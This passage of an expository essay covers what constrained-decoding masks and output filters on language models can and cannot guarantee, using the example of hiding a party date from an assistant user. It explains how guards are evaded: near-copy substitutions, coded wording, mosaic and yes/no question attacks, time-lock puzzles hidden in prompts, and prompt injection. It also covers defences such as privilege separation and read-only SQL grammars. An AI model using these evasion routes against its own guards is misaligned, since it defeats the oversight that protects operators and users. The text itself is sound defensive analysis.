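Another rule requires the agent to return a grammar at the next step after its time runs out. The program checks the time only between steps, so a slow tool call can still overrun the limit. With a two-hour limit and the rules against repeated work, the agent learned a grammar for Amazon's log-query language 3.8 times faster than with few restrictions. Nearly all the queries that the resulting grammar rejected were still invalid, but the share of invalid queries it rejected fell from 55.5% to 17.6%. The temporal rules controlled how the agent worked,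 and a mask built from this grammar would let through most of the invalid queries in the test data.

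## From forbidden strings to forbidden content

A mask can keep a string out of an output, but people usually care about what the output reveals or causes. Suppose a family uses a chat assistant to plan a surprise party for Ana on Saturday 14 June. Ana uses the same assistant, so her brother adds a rule that it must never write "14 June". An exact monitor enforces this rule whatever Ana types, but the assistant can still tell her to keep "June 14th", "the day before Father's Day" or "le quatorze juin" free.

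### One meaning, many wordings

Her brother can forbid these phrases too, but he will never finish the list, because people can always describe a date in another way. A broader rule could ban every number and the name of every month. The assistant then couldn't give Ana a recipe or a train time, but it could still give a date by saying "Father's Day".

Some outputs can't be classified without the question. "Yes" reveals the date if Ana asked whether the party was on 14 June, but is harmless if she asked whether it was raining. A rule based only on the output has to treat both answers the same way.

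*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) shows how wide this gap can be in practice. Language models sometimes copy passages from their training data, and the researchers built a decoder, MemFree, to prevent it. They listed every run of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models. At each step, MemFree removes any token that would complete a listed run. MemFree stores the list in a compact form that can produce false matches but never misses a real one, so no listed run can appear in the output.

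The model still produced near-copies. When MemFree blocked the tenth token of a memorised passage, the model often wrote a near-equivalent, such as "&" for "and", and then continued the passage. One small change in every ten tokens satisfies the rule. Masking makes near-copies likely because the most probable remaining token is often a close substitute.

In 2022, the commercial programming assistant GitHub Copilot had an optional filter with the same weakness. The filter blocked suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code, but some copied code passed because its capitalization or spacing differed from the original, even though users had not asked for these changes.

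### Why no program can judge every meaning

If lists of strings are too crude, a guard could try to judge what an output means. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no algorithm can do this correctly in every case. They rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do.

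Suppose the rule is that the assistant must never write a program that emails the party date to Ana. If we take any program that sends no email and add a final line that sends her the date, the new program breaks the rule only if the original one halts. A perfect check would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same limit rules out exact monitors for some partial programs.

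Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) state in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* exactly when a guard can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permitted ones. If a model can produce every finite text, such a guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a rule forbids, every guard that blocks all of them also blocks infinitely many permitted outputs.

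Real models stop at a maximum length, so they have finitely many possible outputs. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, as an enormous table of which outputs are forbidden. But if the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can take any length limit and produce the correct table.

The theorem also doesn't determine how often a guard will be wrong. For any fixed pattern of use, a finite list of texts covers, say, 99.9% of what the model writes. A guard that passes only the permitted texts on this list lets nothing forbidden through and wrongly blocks at most one output in a thousand, but to build it, somebody has to judge every text on the list.

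Glukhov and colleagues prove a further result that holds even for outputs of limited length. Suppose Ana and the assistant have agreed that "bring a salad" stands for 14 June. A guard that checks only the answer can't determine whether it concerns salad or the party. The theorem assumes that the model can apply any reversible code, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that a coded secret counts as a secret. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code swaps the two, so the permitted text might be the forbidden one encoded, and the guard must therefore permit everything or nothing.

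The last step treats every text that might be a disguise as forbidden. That is a reasonable standard for a guarantee, but it doesn't measure how likely a disguise is. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that models make mistakes when they transform text, and that the theorem doesn't cover guards that read the prompt as well as the answer.

### Guards with less time than the model

Checking the prompt has its own limits. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that must run much faster than the model it protects. This is usually the case because a filter as powerful as the model would need about as much compute and would itself need checking.

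Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. One kind takes a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, the product of two secret primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help, but anyone who knows the primes can skip the repeated squaring. With n = 77, r = 2 and ten squarings, the answer is the remainder when 2 to the power 1,024 is divided by 77. The maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they can replace the exponent 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by 6 × 10, and immediately get 2 to the power 4, or 16.

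The proof locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The locked request then determines the random choices used to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. A filter that could distinguish these prompts from innocent ones would break the puzzle, which the theorem assumes is impossible.

The theorem shows that there are models no fast prompt filter can protect. It doesn't show that any existing model is one of them, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived. The proof also needs a large variety of innocent prompts in which to hide the puzzle, which a form with ten fixed requests wouldn't provide.

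A companion theorem covers filters on outputs, including filters that run longer than the model. Its proof constructs both the model and the definition of harm, under which an output is harmful if it hides a puzzle with a harmful solution. Solving that puzzle takes exponentially longer than running the model, so an ordinary reader couldn't solve it either. I find the theorem weaker evidence about instructions that a person could read and follow.

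Neither theorem affects the soundness of a mask, because a mask doesn't have to judge harm. It only has to recognise strings.

### Harmless answers that add up

A guarantee about each output doesn't extend to a set of outputs. Ana might ask in one chat which month she should keep free of holidays, in another which day of the week suits her brother, and in a third whether he is busy before the 10th. Each answer is harmless alone, but together they narrow down the date. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic attack, and a guard that checks one answer at a time can't detect it.

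Even two permitted outputs can be enough to reveal forbidden content. If the assistant may write only "yes" or "no" and answers truthfully, Ana can ask whether the party is in the first half of the year, then halve the remaining dates with each further question. Nine questions identify one date out of 366, because nine answers have 512 possible combinations. Ana learns the date even though the mask works correctly every time. The attack requires a model that answers accurately and a system that accepts the questions. In other cases, the user must already know how to combine the outputs.

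One defence is to limit how much all the answers reveal in total. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) defines such a limit and gives a method that meets it by randomising responses, which makes them less useful. If the assistant sometimes answered at random, Ana would need more questions, but its honest answers would also be less reliable. Another defence, described in *SAFENLIDB* (2025), a study of database assistants, is to check each new query together with all the earlier ones. This works only if the system can tell which queries come from the same person.

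### Permitted lists and closed formats

Ana's brother could instead list the messages that the assistant may send about her birthday. The mask would then block any wording he hadn't thought of, which a list of forbidden phrases would let through. Glukhov and colleagues propose approved templates of this kind, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". A designer can read every template in advance, but the guarantee doesn't cover whatever fills the blanks.

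With eight permitted messages, the choice of message can still convey up to three yes-or-no facts per answer. The only complete solution is to keep the date from the assistant that talks to Ana. No wording, code or series of questions can then extract it, although the assistant might guess it. This guarantee comes from access control and doesn't need a mask.

Closed formats work better when the aim is to stop instructions from passing between programs. An agent that reads web pages or emails may follow commands hidden in them, which is known as prompt injection. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, divide the agent into two models. The first reads the untrusted text but can't act. It can pass only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list to the second, which acts without seeing the text. Constrained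 decoding enforces this format.

In their shopping agent, the reader turns each product review into two integers, one of which rates the reviewer's support for the product from 0 to 10. A command hidden in a review can change those integers, but it can't reach the model that makes the purchase. Injection attacks never succeeded against the three agents they built this way.

A closed format must also limit how much information it can carry. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long list of permitted values could encode a message. An integer of unlimited size could do the same, so the schema should also limit its range, as the 0-to-10 scale does. These limits don't stop a false review from giving a product a high score. The researchers exclude misleading information from their guarantee, which covers only commands.

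### A database that the model can only read

Forbidding strings comes closest to preventing harm when the harm requires a particular command. For example, a model connected only to a database can't delete a customer's record without sending a command that deletes it. If the grammar contains only read queries and the mask enforces it correctly, no prompt can make the decoder produce that command, even if the model would write a deletion once in 100,000 queries without the mask.

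Arjmandi's SQL engine works this way. For an analyst who may only read data, it removes the insert, update and delete commands and allows only the names of tables the analyst may see. A test program tried every combination of tokens in 58 attempts to spell a forbidden command or name, and none succeeded. It reached all nine permitted targets included as a control.

*AgentNLQ* (2026), another database agent, instead blocks a list of nine commands that change data. The list omits `GRANT`, which changes users' permissions, so something else has to block it. A grammar that allows only read queries excludes `GRANT` without naming it.

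But the grammar must constrain the whole query. In the PostgreSQL database system, a query that begins with `SELECT` can create a table if it contains `INTO`, and can change data by calling certain functions. As a second barrier, *SQL Query Engine* (2026) opens its database connection in read-only mode, so the database rejects changes whatever the model writes.

If the harm is loss of data, this second barrier matters more, because it limits what the database does and not just what the model writes. The mask is still useful because it steers the model towards a query that will run, and it can apply rules that the connection doesn't. Neither barrier covers other routes to harm. For example, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a typical database agent that also runs Python code, which an SQL grammar doesn't restrict.

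Amer and colleagues give a theoretical reason to restrict actions. Even when no guard can judge every program from its text, a monitor that checks each action before it happens can enforce the ban exactly, as long as the designer can list the harmful actions and the monitor can stop them.

### Reading can also do harm

A read-only rule doesn't stop a query from revealing secret data. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana, 2026) uses a mask to control how a query uses each column. A salary, for example, may appear only inside a count, sum or average. The decoder tracks which part of the query it is writing and removes the columns that the policy forbids there. If no permitted column remains, it returns a refusal, which the designers included as a possible output.

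On a benchmark of 19,624 questions, three open models broke the access rules in 1.7% to 40.9% of cases when the prompt only stated the rules, and in none when the mask was applied. Arjmandi proves that a left-to-right grammar mask can't enforce separate column rules for each table in full SQL, because a query names its columns before its tables. The two results are compatible because Miyamoto and colleagues' guarantee covers only a fragment of SQL and their decoder tracks more than the grammar.

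A query can obey the salary rule and still reveal a salary. If names may appear in conditions, the model can write a query for the average salary of everyone named Ana Silva, which is her exact salary if only one person has that name. A rule that every average must cover at least five people would block this query. But someone could still request the total of ten salaries, say 520,000, then the total without Ana's, 470,000, and subtract to find that she earns 50,000. Partly for this reason, Miyamoto and colleagues limit their guarantee to single queries.

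### Mistakes in the rule, and control over it

A correct decoder enforces even a badly written rule. Miyamoto and colleagues assigned their salary-style restrictions automatically, from column names and from how existing queries used each column, and didn't compare the results with human judgements. A private phone number in a column called `contact2` might therefore get the wrong label. The mask would then let it through, and the measured leakage would still be zero because no rule was broken.

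Some errors come from deliberate simplifications. On 315 JSON schemas, Arjmandi's engine accepted invalid data in 68 cases, all because it ignores certain limits on values.

A rule can also forbid too much. If the assistant can't write "14 June", it can't tell Ana that her dentist has moved her appointment to that day. Amer and colleagues argue that safety assessments should count such losses, since a blocked output may contain a warning or a remedy. Their theorem doesn't show that any particular filter has caused this kind of harm.

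Whoever sets the constraint can also use it to stop a model from refusing, so who controls it is a security matter. Dang and Ermon warn that misuse of their method could produce well-formed but malicious tool calls or database queries.

An operator should therefore protect the rule as carefully as the database's permissions, and record which version was in force. Arjmandi's engine logs each token with an identifier for the mask that allowed it, and links the entries so that later changes can be detected. In a test of 1,000 logs, replaying them reproduced every mask exactly, and the check for changes caught all 1,000 alterations introduced. An auditor can use such a log to establish what the model was allowed to write, but still has to judge whether the rule was good.
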